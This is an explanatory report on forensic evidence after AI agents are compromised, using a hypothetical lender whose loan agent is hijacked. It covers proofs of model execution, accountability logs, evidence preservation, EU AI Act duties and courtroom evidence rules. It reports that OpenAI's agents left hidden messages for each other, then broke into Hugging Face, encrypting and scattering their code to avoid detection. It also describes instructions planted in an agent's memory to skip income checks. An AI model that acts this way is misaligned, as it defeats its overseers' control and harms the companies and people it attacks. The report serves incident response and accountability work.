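A provider can prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, so customers don't have to trust the provider or a chip maker. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. It answers requests as usual, then proves that it has a computation by that model that leads from the request to the response. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

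The proof covers random samples of the work. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability:

1 − (1 − σ)^k

At the default threshold of σ = 0.5, if half the computation is wrong, 105 samples would all miss the bad parts with probability 1/2^105. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest provider can retry in private until the samples miss, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts. However, a provider that skips just under half the work stays within the permitted limit. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 means a proof needs about 6.6 times as many samples. The default is enough to catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, since all of that computation is wrong.

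Proving one response from a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. At one decision a second, the lender's provider would need about 450 processors just for the proofs. It could instead prove only disputed decisions if it kept the data from the original computation. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' responses, so the approval based on the false bureau file could still have a valid proof.

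### PeerReview: evidence from the other side

To expose that file, the lender needs evidence from the bureau. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of organisations that don't trust each other. Each computer, or node, logs every message it sends or receives. With each message, the sender includes a signed hash of its log up to that point, and the receiver replies with one of its own. Each side can then prove that the other logged the message. Other nodes, acting as witnesses, regularly fetch a node's log, run its inputs through a reference copy of the software, and compare the outputs with those in the log.

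PeerReview gives two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** If a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes that node or an accomplice, or suspects one of them permanently. The same permanent suspicion falls on a node that never acknowledges a message.
- **Accuracy:** No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

Completeness in this sense means catching faulty nodes, which is different from having every entry in a log.

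If the bureau and the lender both used PeerReview, the bureau would have the lender's signed acknowledgement of a file showing repayments of €1,400. If the intruder replaced that file in the log with the €200 version, the log would contradict the acknowledgement. The intruder could refuse to acknowledge the file, but the bureau's witnesses would then suspect the lender.

PeerReview's guarantees assume that nobody can forge a correct node's signature, that messages eventually arrive, and that at least one computer among a node and its witnesses is correct. The software must also give the same output every time for the same input, which hosted language models don't. The lender could get around this by logging the model's replies as inputs from an outside service, so that witnesses replay only the ordinary code around the model. PeerReview can't check whether an outside input is true. Haeberlen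 and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and the doctored payslip is a similar problem. The lender would need another source, such as the employer, to detect it.

### Audita: protection against false blame

PeerReview protects a node that follows the rules from being accused of breaking them. It doesn't settle who is responsible when an innocent party contributed to the harm. Suppose another firm's agent checks applicants' employers for the lender. An intruder who controls the loan agent could program it to pay a thief only after an employer report arrives. The payment would not have happened without that honest report, so the other firm's agent is one of its causes.

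Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, address this problem for groups of AI agents and robots. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages it acts on. After an incident, Audita discards messages whose effects never reached the harm, then replays the incident without particular messages to see whether the harm still occurs. It grades responsibility as:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

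X is a smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and W is any set of other messages that the test has to hold fixed. If two managers each order a wrongful payment and either order would be enough to trigger it, preventing the payment requires removing both orders, so each manager gets ½.

Audita reports this causal involvement separately from culpability. It finds a party culpable only if that party broke a duty registered in advance, either through its own signed messages or by failing to send a required one. The employer-checking agent could be fully involved in the theft (ρ = 1) and still be cleared because it reported honestly. Du and Chen say this generalises PeerReview's accuracy guarantee from breaking a protocol to degrees of responsibility.

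The researchers tested Audita with attacks of this type in 600 simulated incidents. The attacker made an innocent party fully involved every time, but Audita never found that party culpable and always identified the attacker. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but forgeries had no effect on the signed version. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

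The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **Replay:** Investigators can rerun the system exactly. With hosted models, they get only statistical support.
- **Recorded communication:** The parties influence each other only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some responsibility disappeared from view, but Audita didn't shift it onto anyone else.
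- **Safe keys:** Nobody steals a signing key, although the owner of a key may be malicious.

The intruder on the lender's server violates the last assumption, because from 14:00 they can sign as the loan agent. Audita could then find the lender's agent culpable for messages the intruder wrote. It would still protect the bank, the bureau and the employer-checking firm from false blame if their keys were safe.

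Du and Chen also prove that if honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. For example, if the loan agent's duties didn't include calling the employer, Audita would clear the agent even though approving application 12,000 was a mistake. All these results come from simulations and small language-model experiments, and nobody has yet reported using Audita in a real dispute.

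### Estimating the compromise time

Investigators can rarely observe the takeover directly, so they estimate t_c from evidence that it happened before or after certain times.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last attested restart with approved software | The takeover came later | The measurement may not cover the part the intruder controlled |
| Oldest backup that contains the intruder's program | The takeover came before the backup | The program may not have been running yet |
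| First difference between the log and the bureau's records | The takeover came before that entry | An ordinary fault can cause a difference |
| First payment that nobody at the lender can explain | The takeover came before the payment | A thief with a stolen bank password doesn't need the server |
| Signs of an attack in the server's own logs | An approximate time | The intruder can delete or invent them |

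The result is usually a range of possible times. For example, the server may have restarted cleanly on Monday at 08:00 and first contradicted the bureau on Friday at 14:00. When deciding which entries to trust, the lender should assume the takeover happened on Monday. But it should not blame the intruder for every bad decision since then, or it could excuse its own mistakes by dating the break-in early. To attribute a decision from Wednesday to the intruder, the lender needs separate evidence that the intruder interfered with that decision.

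If the estimated time of the break-in then moves back by a week, none of the 18,000 entries in the main example would predate it, so none would be protected. An agent running day and night would have 604,800 more entries in doubt. Most of these are probably true, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden has little reason to interfere with ordinary loans. But the lender can no longer show this from its own signatures, and the receipts it sent that week were signed by the same compromised server.

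Roots published during the week are still useful because they show that nobody later rewrote the entries to fit the investigation, even if the entries were false to begin with. If the intruder made a false entry on Tuesday, investigators can compare it, as it stood when the lender published the root, with bank statements and bureau records. They can start with the loans that were paid out, since those cost the most and the bank has a record of each one.

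Refusals are harder to check because no money moved. The 13:20 entry refusing the applicant would now be in doubt, although her letter and the bureau's file still support it. Nobody outside the lender can confirm that the agent ran the policy check or that no employee intervened.

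## Preservation: saving evidence while the breach is being handled

Preservation means keeping evidence available and unchanged from the first alarm to the end of the last inquiry. Much of the evidence investigators need to estimate t_c or replay a decision exists only on the compromised server, and staff can easily destroy that evidence while trying to repair the server.

Suppose the lender's bank calls at 14:20 to ask about the €20,000 payment. The engineer on duty treats the problem as an ordinary fault. She restarts the server, restores last night's backup, switches the agent back to last month's model and clears the notes it has saved. Lending resumes at 14:40, but by then the backup has overwritten the day's log, including the record of the applicant's refusal, and the restart has wiped whatever the intruder was running in memory.

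| Response | What it can destroy | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | Running programs, open connections, log messages still waiting in memory | Pause the machine and copy its memory first |
| Restore a backup | Every entry since the backup, and the intruder's files | Restore onto a new machine and keep the old disk |
| Roll back the model or prompt | The version that made the disputed decisions | Save the current version before switching |
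| Clear the agent's memory | Planted instructions and the time they arrived | Move suspicious notes where the agent cannot read them |
| Let retention timers run | Old entries, backups, other firms' records | Suspend deletion |
| Replace all keys | The only means of decrypting stored entries | Stop using the old keys but keep a copy offline |

If the note about skipping income checks came from the attachment to application 17,940, clearing the agent's memory deletes both the note and the evidence of which later decisions it affected. The design by Sardianos and colleagues allows for quarantining a suspicious piece of memory instead, and a witness records the quarantine.

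OpenAI deleted possible evidence while cleaning up after a security incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how AI agents at the company had been leaving each other messages on an internal server for software packages. On 4 July 2026, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. Five days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into another company, and OpenAI did not connect that attack with its own investigation until 20 July. The timeline does not mention a copy of the messages. Some record evidently survived, because OpenAI could later describe a note that an agent wrote in May, but an investigator would want the originals.

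### An order of work

NIST's current guide to incident response, SP 800-61 revision 3 (April 2025), calls for organisations to collect data about an incident and preserve their integrity and provenance, but it does not give a sequence of steps. The IETF's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002) suggests starting with the data that disappear fastest, so memory comes before disks, and disks before archives. It also warns against shutting a machine down before collection is complete and against trusting the programs on it.

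Those guidelines predate AI agents and have no step for a prompt or a model. The lender could adapt them as follows:

1. Seal the current log and anchor it.
2. Copy the volatile state, meaning everything that would vanish if the server lost power.
3. Save the model, prompt, policy and memory versions in use.
4. Suspend deletion.
5. Contain the intruder.

To seal the log, someone uses a clean machine to copy it, compute its root and send the root to the lender's external anchor. The root would reveal any attempt by the lender to edit out its own mistakes after the alarm, but it does not prove that the 1,200 or so entries written since 14:00 are true. If a separate store also holds a copy, the lender should seal both, since any difference between them may be a trace of the intruder.

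To capture volatile state, the engineer can pause a virtual machine from the hosting provider's console and copy its memory from there. At one gigabyte a second, copying 64 gigabytes takes about a minute. Pausing the machine also stops the intruder, which achieves much of the containment. A physical server can't be paused this way, so the engineer has to copy its memory while the intruder is still active.

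The memory copy contains the current signing key. Unlike a routine snapshot, it gives the intruder nothing new, because after t_c they can already read the server's memory. But anyone else who steals it could forge later entries, so it needs as much protection as the server did.

The lender should save the contents of each version, such as the policy's text, the prompt, the list of tools and the agent's saved notes. Labels on the compromised server may be false, so the lender should also copy the official versions from wherever its developers keep them. If a provider hosts the model, the lender can ask it to preserve its records of the day's calls and to give notice before withdrawing that release of the model.

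The lender should suspend deletion of the log, the backups and the agent's memory, including records from well before the estimated t_c, because that estimate may change. It also has to write to the bank, the bureau and the letter service to ask them to do the same, since their own deletion schedules keep running. If a clean-up job is due at 14:25, suspending deletion comes first.

While an engineer handles the breach, a colleague should write down who did what and when, and keep the notes somewhere other than the server. Without them, an investigator cannot easily tell the engineer's login at 14:23 from one of the intruder's.

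### When stopping the harm comes first

Suppose the intruder is taking €20,000 every five minutes. Ten minutes of careful copying would cost the lender €40,000. The lender should call the bank before it starts on the list, because the bank can block the lender's outgoing payments within moments and stop the theft without touching the server. Blocking the server's outgoing traffic at the network would also keep applicants' income data from leaving, but the IETF's guidelines warn that some intruders leave programs that wipe the evidence when a machine loses its connection.

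Some harm cannot be stopped from outside. If an intruder is using an agent to interfere with a hospital's ventilation, staff should cut the agent's power or switch to manual control, and accept the loss of its memory. The previous edition of NIST's guide, from 2012, listed potential damage and evidence preservation among the factors in choosing how to contain an incident, without ranking them. Danger to people should outweigh preserving evidence. When money is at risk, the lender can compare the likely loss per minute with the value of the evidence it would save by waiting. It should agree on a threshold in advance, because an engineer alone at 14:20 is badly placed to work one out. Whoever decides to skip a step should record the reason, so that an investigator does not mistake the gap for the intruder's work.

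### The Hugging Face reconstruction

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July.

The main source for this reconstruction was a set of logs on another company's machine, which the agents had worked from. Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from it while trying to stop the intrusion. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators traced these logs to individual commands and matched them with Hugging Face's own records, including those from the machines that process datasets. This matching was important because the agents had full control of the outside machine and could have altered the logs. If the other company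 had wiped the machine as a precaution, much of the reconstruction would probably have been impossible.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed, so a log of only successful commands would have left out most of what they tried.

The agents had also split up and encrypted much of their code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed passwords and keys. The investigators found the others after reproducing the encryption key. A company that kept only the readable parts of its logs would have lost the rest and might have left stolen credentials in use.

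Hugging Face considered the actions too numerous to review by hand, so it used language models to decode the material and build the timeline. The first models it tried were commercial ones, which blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this reduced days of work to hours. The lender could prepare by choosing and testing such a model before a breach. It would still need people to check the timeline against the original logs, since a model can misread an entry.

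The first disclosure, on 16 July, left open which model had driven the attack and whether customers' data were affected. By 27 July Hugging Face had established that OpenAI's models were responsible, and that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. Other points remained uncertain:

- Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most, not all, of their code. Nobody knows what share of the agents' actions the 17,600 represent.
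- Records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying of an internal database, according to noze. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review does not prove that nothing left.
- Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines. Its first disclosure does not mention whether it copied their memory and disks beforehand.
- The account came from the victim, and noze noted that no independent forensic team had confirmed it.

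Outsiders later supplied part of that confirmation. The agents had stored pieces of code in links on a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, from September 2026, describes how researchers collected these links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own findings and called them duplicates, but it had not known about this list of links. The 80,000 figure counts code the agents prepared, while the 17,600 figure counts actions they took, so the gap does not mean that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. The links had stayed public for over two months, apparently without anyone preserving them on purpose. A firm in the same position should ask every outside service an intruder used to keep its records, because they may otherwise be lost.

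### The AI Act's logging and reporting duties

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the logging and retention duties by 16 months for systems like the lender's. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, those duties start on 2 August 2028.

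| Article | Duty | Who must comply | Start date for credit systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | Provider (the firm that develops the system or sells it under its name) | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months | Deployer (the firm that uses the system) | 2 December 2027 |
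| 73 | Report serious incidents; inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause | Provider | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

The rows for Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) follow the wording the EU adopted in 2024. A lender that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer than six months.

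Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events but doesn't mention tamper evidence, so an ordinary text file might satisfy it. The six-month minimum for keeping records is also short for a breach. If the lender kept only the minimum and nobody noticed the intruder for seven months, it would have lost the first month's entries, about 2.6 million if its agent ran day and night. Those entries are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

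ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, is meant to give technical detail on logging by AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, and the regulation gives late standards as one reason for the postponement. A firm that follows the standard would be legally presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and cites it in the Official Journal. Publication by ISO is not enough. A lender that designs its log around a draft may have to change the log later.

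Under *Article 73* (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the reporting deadline depends on the harm. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or what Freshfields, a law firm, summarises as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it need not rush its analysis, but it does need to preserve the evidence for the full report.

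A break-in is not always a serious incident under the Act. The definition includes "serious harm to property", but a theft of €20,000 may not meet that threshold. It also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which could cover refusals that unlawfully discriminated against applicants. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a credit system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only incidents in this second category.

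Article 73 limits how firms can alter the system during an investigation, but it requires them to give notice, not get permission, and does not require them to leave a dangerous system running. The paragraph that sets this limit also requires corrective action, and it leaves unclear whether switching to an older model to stop an attack counts as an investigation. The lender can largely avoid this problem by saving the current version before changing anything and announcing the change in its first report.

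It is doubtful whether Article 73 already binds the lender. The 2026 regulation kept Article 73's start date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also provides that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts a credit system in use in December 2026. The opposing argument is that Article 73 would then apply to almost nothing until December 2027, so its earlier start date would have little point. A cautious lender would prepare now to report.

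The Act required official guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission was consulting on a draft until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

### Keeping records and erasing them

Suspending deletion conflicts with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets a firm keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a specific purpose and gives people a right to demand erasure. The law makes exceptions for data that a firm has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims, so the lender can usually hold the relevant records during an investigation. The lender would struggle to justify keeping every applicant's income indefinitely in case of another breach. A suspension is easier to defend if it has a stated reason, a defined range of entries and a review date. The AI Act's six-month minimum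 retention period also doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

One compromise is to keep hashes longer than contents. Sardianos and colleagues include this in their design because a dishonest recorder could otherwise wait for the evidence to be deleted at the end of the retention period. If the lender deletes the contents of entry 15,600 after five years but keeps its hash for ten, a forged version presented in year seven would not match the hash, while the applicant's genuine copy would. If nobody has a copy, a dishonest recorder could still get rid of the contents by waiting for them to expire.

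The lender also has to decide whether to keep r, the random value that prevents people from guessing an entry from its hash. If it keeps r, someone could still test guesses about the deleted contents. If it deletes r, the applicant will need her own copy of r to prove that her copy of the entry is genuine, so the lender should send her both together.

The hash may be personal data, depending on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for a firm that can identify the people without being personal data for a recipient that cannot. By that reasoning, a hash that the lender stores beside an application number is probably personal data for the lender, at least while the lender can connect that number to a name. A root held by a timestamping authority is probably not personal data for the authority.

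Another compromise is to encrypt the contents and destroy the key when the time comes to erase them. This works even for write-once discs and for old backups that nobody can edit. The Agent Flight Recorder looks well suited to it, because Bindschaedler and colleagues store encrypted contents separately from the hashes and give each entry its own key. But they designed those keys for selective disclosure, and the way the recorder derives them makes erasure harder:

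- batch key: K_t = HKDF(master, t)
- entry key: k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, t identifies the batch, and i identifies the entry. If the lender destroys the key for entry 15,600, anyone with the master secret can recompute it. To erase that entry alone, the lender would have to save the keys of the other 99 entries in batch 155 and the batch keys of the day's other 179 batches, then destroy the master secret, K_155 and the entry's own key. It would then have 278 keys to store and need a new master secret for later batches. The lender can avoid this by choosing an independent random key for each entry. Each key is 32 bytes, so a lender that made one decision a second around the clock would accumulate about a gigabyte of keys a year.

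Destroying an entry's encryption key does not remove every trace of the entry. In the Flight Recorder, the time, the name of the tool and a hash of the unencrypted contents stay readable, so someone can still guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. Copies of the key may survive in backups, and an intruder who copied both the key and the encrypted entry before the key was destroyed can still read the entry. The encryption might also fail in future. For these reasons, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether destroying a key counts as erasure or only as a strong safeguard.

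Easy erasure also helps an intruder who gains access to the master secret, because deleting those 32 bytes makes every entry's contents unreadable and is much faster than wiping the log. The lender therefore needs a backup of its keys that no single person can delete. When it erases an applicant's data, it must also delete the corresponding key from that backup.

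## Evidential weight: what a surviving record can prove

Suppose the breach leads to a lawsuit, and the lender offers its log as evidence. The log is authentic if it is what the lender claims it is. It is admissible if the rules allow the court to consider it. Its weight is how much it should influence whoever decides the facts. The log entry for the loan that the intruder invented at 14:05 is an authentic entry from the lender's server, and a court might admit it, but it deserves almost no weight as evidence that anyone applied for a loan.

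### Showing that the log is genuine

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticity. The lender needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the lender claims. An engineer who knows the system can testify to this. Alternatively, under Rule 901(b)(9), the lender can describe the system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed this second route. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which suggests that courts still expect a person to vouch for the system.

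Since December 2017, a witness's written certificate can replace their appearance in court if the other side doesn't dispute it. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* says the certificate must contain the certifier's qualifications, the process they followed and the substance of what they would say in court. A bare assertion that the system works isn't enough. The Texas essay describes a federal court in Mississippi that rejected certificates for data on a delivery truck's movements because they didn't address the system's accuracy. An engineer couldn't honestly certify the lender's server for the period after 14:00. For the morning's entries, the engineer would have to explain the evidence for t_c.

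*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) illustrates Rule 902(14) with a technician who copies a suspect's phone in San Diego, uses a hash to confirm that the copy is identical, and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta for analysis. The technician can certify the copy instead of testifying. The lender's engineer could copy and hash the server's disk at 14:30 and certify the copy in the same way. If a laboratory later computes the same hash from the copy, nobody has changed it since the engineer made it.

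But the intruder had the original for half an hour before the engineer copied it, so the lender's chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and when, includes the intruder. The copy may be an exact copy of an altered log. To cover the earlier period, the lender also needs to compare the copy with a root it published before 14:00.

Even a genuine log may not identify the person behind an account. In *United States v. Browne*, which the 2016 article discusses, prosecutors offered a defendant's Facebook chats as evidence. The appeals court held that Facebook's business records could confirm which accounts exchanged messages and when, but not the messages' contents, because Facebook never checked them. Prosecutors had to link the account to the defendant with other evidence, such as his statement to the police and a phone found at his home. Likewise, a certificate for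 the lender's approval field would show that someone clicked "approve" under a manager's account, but not that the manager did.

If the manager also typed "checked with the employer", that note is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The certificate doesn't remove the hearsay objection. A server-generated timestamp isn't hearsay, because under the federal rules only a person can make a statement.

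### Rule 707 and the English presumption

A genuine record of an AI system's conclusion may still be unreliable. If a human expert testifies that an applicant couldn't afford a loan, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. A party might avoid that test by having an employee print out the same conclusion from a model. In August 2025 a federal advisory committee published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 after mixed public comments, but did not put it forward (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

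Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, so the Texas essay gives December 2029 as the earliest the rule could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

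Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, according to an abstract reprinted in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts could then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones to admit. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

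Whether Rule 707 would cover the lender's log probably depends on what the lender wants to prove. The rule could apply if the lender offers entry 15,600 as proof that the applicant couldn't afford the loan, because that relies on the model's judgement. If the lender only wants to prove that the agent refused her at 13:20, it is relying on the recording software, and the rule probably wouldn't apply.

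Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. An older law had made computer evidence inadmissible unless it met technical requirements, but Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, using evidence from a computer system that turned out to be faulty.

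The research project Probable Futures argues that the defendants had no way to rebut the presumption, and that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. The UK government has argued that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not protect against parties who mislead a court.

Both arguments apply to a breach. Suppose the lender accuses an employee of theft because the intruder's forged entry names her as the approver. A proven break-in is evidence that the computer was not operating correctly, so it should defeat the presumption. But she can use the break-in only if she learns about it, and the lender has most of the information. A prosecutor who had to prove that the log was reliable would at least have to ask the lender about security.

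### Inferences from lost records

If the log is gone, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a US federal court can do about it in a civil case. The commentary *Rule 37(e)* (2015) sets out three conditions:

1. The party should have preserved the records because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. It lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them.
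3. Nobody can restore them or replace them from another source.

If all three hold and the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. For example, it can treat certain facts as established or let the jury hear about the loss. The court can allow an adverse inference, in which the jury may assume that the missing records were unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Before 2015, several appeals courts accepted negligence as enough. Allman (2024) describes the current requirement as "specific intent".

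The break-in may excuse the loss of records the intruder destroyed, but not of those the lender's staff destroyed afterwards. If the intruder deletes entry 15,600 at 14:06, nobody yet expects a lawsuit over that refusal, so the first condition probably isn't met. By the time the engineer restores the backup and overwrites the day's log, the bank has already called about a €20,000 payment that nobody can explain. A court could find that the lender should have expected a dispute over the payment and that overwriting the log was unreasonable. A statutory duty to retain logs doesn't settle the first condition, though a court may take a breach of that duty into account.

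A special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case, considered a similar excuse in *MasterObjects v. Amazon* (2022). According to the National Law Review, ransomware had locked MasterObjects out of its data from before 2016. The company spent hundreds of hours trying to recover the data, and the FBI and its insurer advised against paying the ransom. The special master found no evidence that MasterObjects had failed to take reasonable steps, or that the data were "lost", since they still existed in locked form. Amazon objected that it couldn't know what was in documents it had never seen, but the special master required positive proof of harm.

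This ruling gives the lender only limited support. Overwritten entries no longer exist, so the first reason wouldn't help. The demand for positive proof is also hard to reconcile with the official note to Rule 37(e), which doesn't place the burden of proving or disproving harm on either side. Amazon's briefs hadn't cited the rule. The finding about reasonable steps is more useful, because it suggests that a well-protected victim need not be penalized for damage done by an attacker. The note adds that courts may have to consider how far a party knew about a risk and protected against it. A lender that kept its only log on the agent's server would have difficulty showing that it had protected the log adequately.

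### How far an approval should shift belief

Once a court admits an entry, somebody still has to decide how much it proves. Suppose the lender paid out €30,000 on a loan that required a person's approval, and the entry reads "approved by a human". An investigator can measure its weight with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the entry is under two explanations:

LR = P(entry | a person approved) / P(entry | nobody approved)

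The vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 means that the entry is equally likely either way and proves nothing. To update a belief, the investigator expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

odds after reading the entry = odds before × LR

The numbers in this example are invented. The entry records a person's approval 99% of the time when someone approved the loan, and 1% of the time when nobody did, because of an ordinary fault such as an automatic click. If the intruder couldn't have changed the entry, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. An investigator who started with even odds that a person approved the loan would end at 99 to 1, a probability of 99%.

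Now let g be the chance that, if nobody approved the loan, the intruder wrote the approval. Assume that the intruder never removes a genuine approval. The lower half of the ratio becomes:

P(entry | nobody approved) = g + (1 − g) × 0.01

| Situation | g | LR | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored before a known t_c | 0 | 99 | 99% | 92% |
| Anchored, but t_c is uncertain | 0.05 | 16.6 | 94% | 65% |
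| Not anchored, intruder might have written it | 0.5 | 1.96 | 66% | 18% |
| Not anchored, intruder very probably would have | 0.9 | 1.10 | 52% | 11% |

In the last row, the entry barely changes the investigator's mind. The second row assumes a 10% chance that the takeover came before the lender published the root, and a 50% chance that the intruder would then have forged this approval. Their product is g = 0.05. This small doubt about t_c reduces the ratio from 99 to about 17.

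An anchor can't make up for an unreliable approval field. If ordinary faults produced false approvals 5% of the time, the ratio for an anchored entry would fall to 19.8, however securely the lender published the root. A signature from the manager's own device would help more.

The starting belief matters too. An investigator who has already heard the manager deny approving the loan might start from 10%. In a civil case, the court usually asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Starting from 10%, the entry in the second row is enough to meet that standard, but the entry in the third row isn't.

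If a separate permissions server also recorded the approval, and that record has a ratio of 20, the investigator can multiply the two ratios. In the third row, 1.96 × 20 gives about 39, which raises even odds to 98%. This works only if the errors in the two records are independent. If one stolen login gave the intruder access to both servers, the second record might add almost nothing.

### Evidence tiers and readiness levels

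HANSARD, the design that separates an agent's execution from its evidence, uses four evidence tiers instead of such calculations. Sardianos and colleagues limit what an investigator may conclude at each tier.

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from events that occurred together | Ideas to investigate; not evidence |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proofs that it is unaltered and complete | What the system recorded; advice on repairs |
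| E2 | E1, plus replays that test what would have happened otherwise, with the uncertainty stated | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | Which party is responsible |

The operator's preparations limit the tier it can reach. At readiness level L0, it has no sealed recording and can't get beyond E0. At L1, it has listed the channels it records, stored what a replay needs and set alarm thresholds, so it can reach E1 and E2. At L2, it also has standing agreements with other organisations, which make E3 possible. The tiers are a proposed discipline for investigators, not a legal test. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real evidence to stop at E1 and warn that naming a culprit on that basis would produce confident mistakes.

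They also claim that work done after an incident can't supply a tier that the operator didn't prepare for. Outside records look like a counterexample. Investigators learned much about the DigiNotar and Hugging Face attacks from browser requests and public links that nobody had set aside as evidence. If the lender were at L0, this claim would limit every finding about its breach to E0, but the bank's statement would still be good evidence that €20,000 had left the account.

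Sardianos and colleagues could reply that each tier includes the ones below it. The bank's statement doesn't show what the model read or whether the agent's log is complete, so it can't satisfy E1, let alone E3. The bank also made its record at the time of the payment, even though the investigators only found it later.

This reply preserves the claim as a statement about the tiers, but it also shows that they are too coarse. If nobody recorded what the model read at 14:05, nobody can recover it for certain later, but an investigator can still prove facts that someone else recorded. It would be better to grade each finding by the records that bear on it. The finding that the payment was made could then rank high while the finding about its cause stayed at E0. Preparation would still matter, because without an agreement the lender depends on the bank having kept its records and being willing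 to share them.

### What happened, what caused it and who answers for it

The bank's statement can prove that the payment happened, but not why. Either the intruder or a dishonest employee could have sent it through the agent. To show that the break-in caused the payment, investigators need evidence that the payment would not have happened without the break-in. Similarly, replaying application 12,000 without the hidden sentence could test that sentence's effect.

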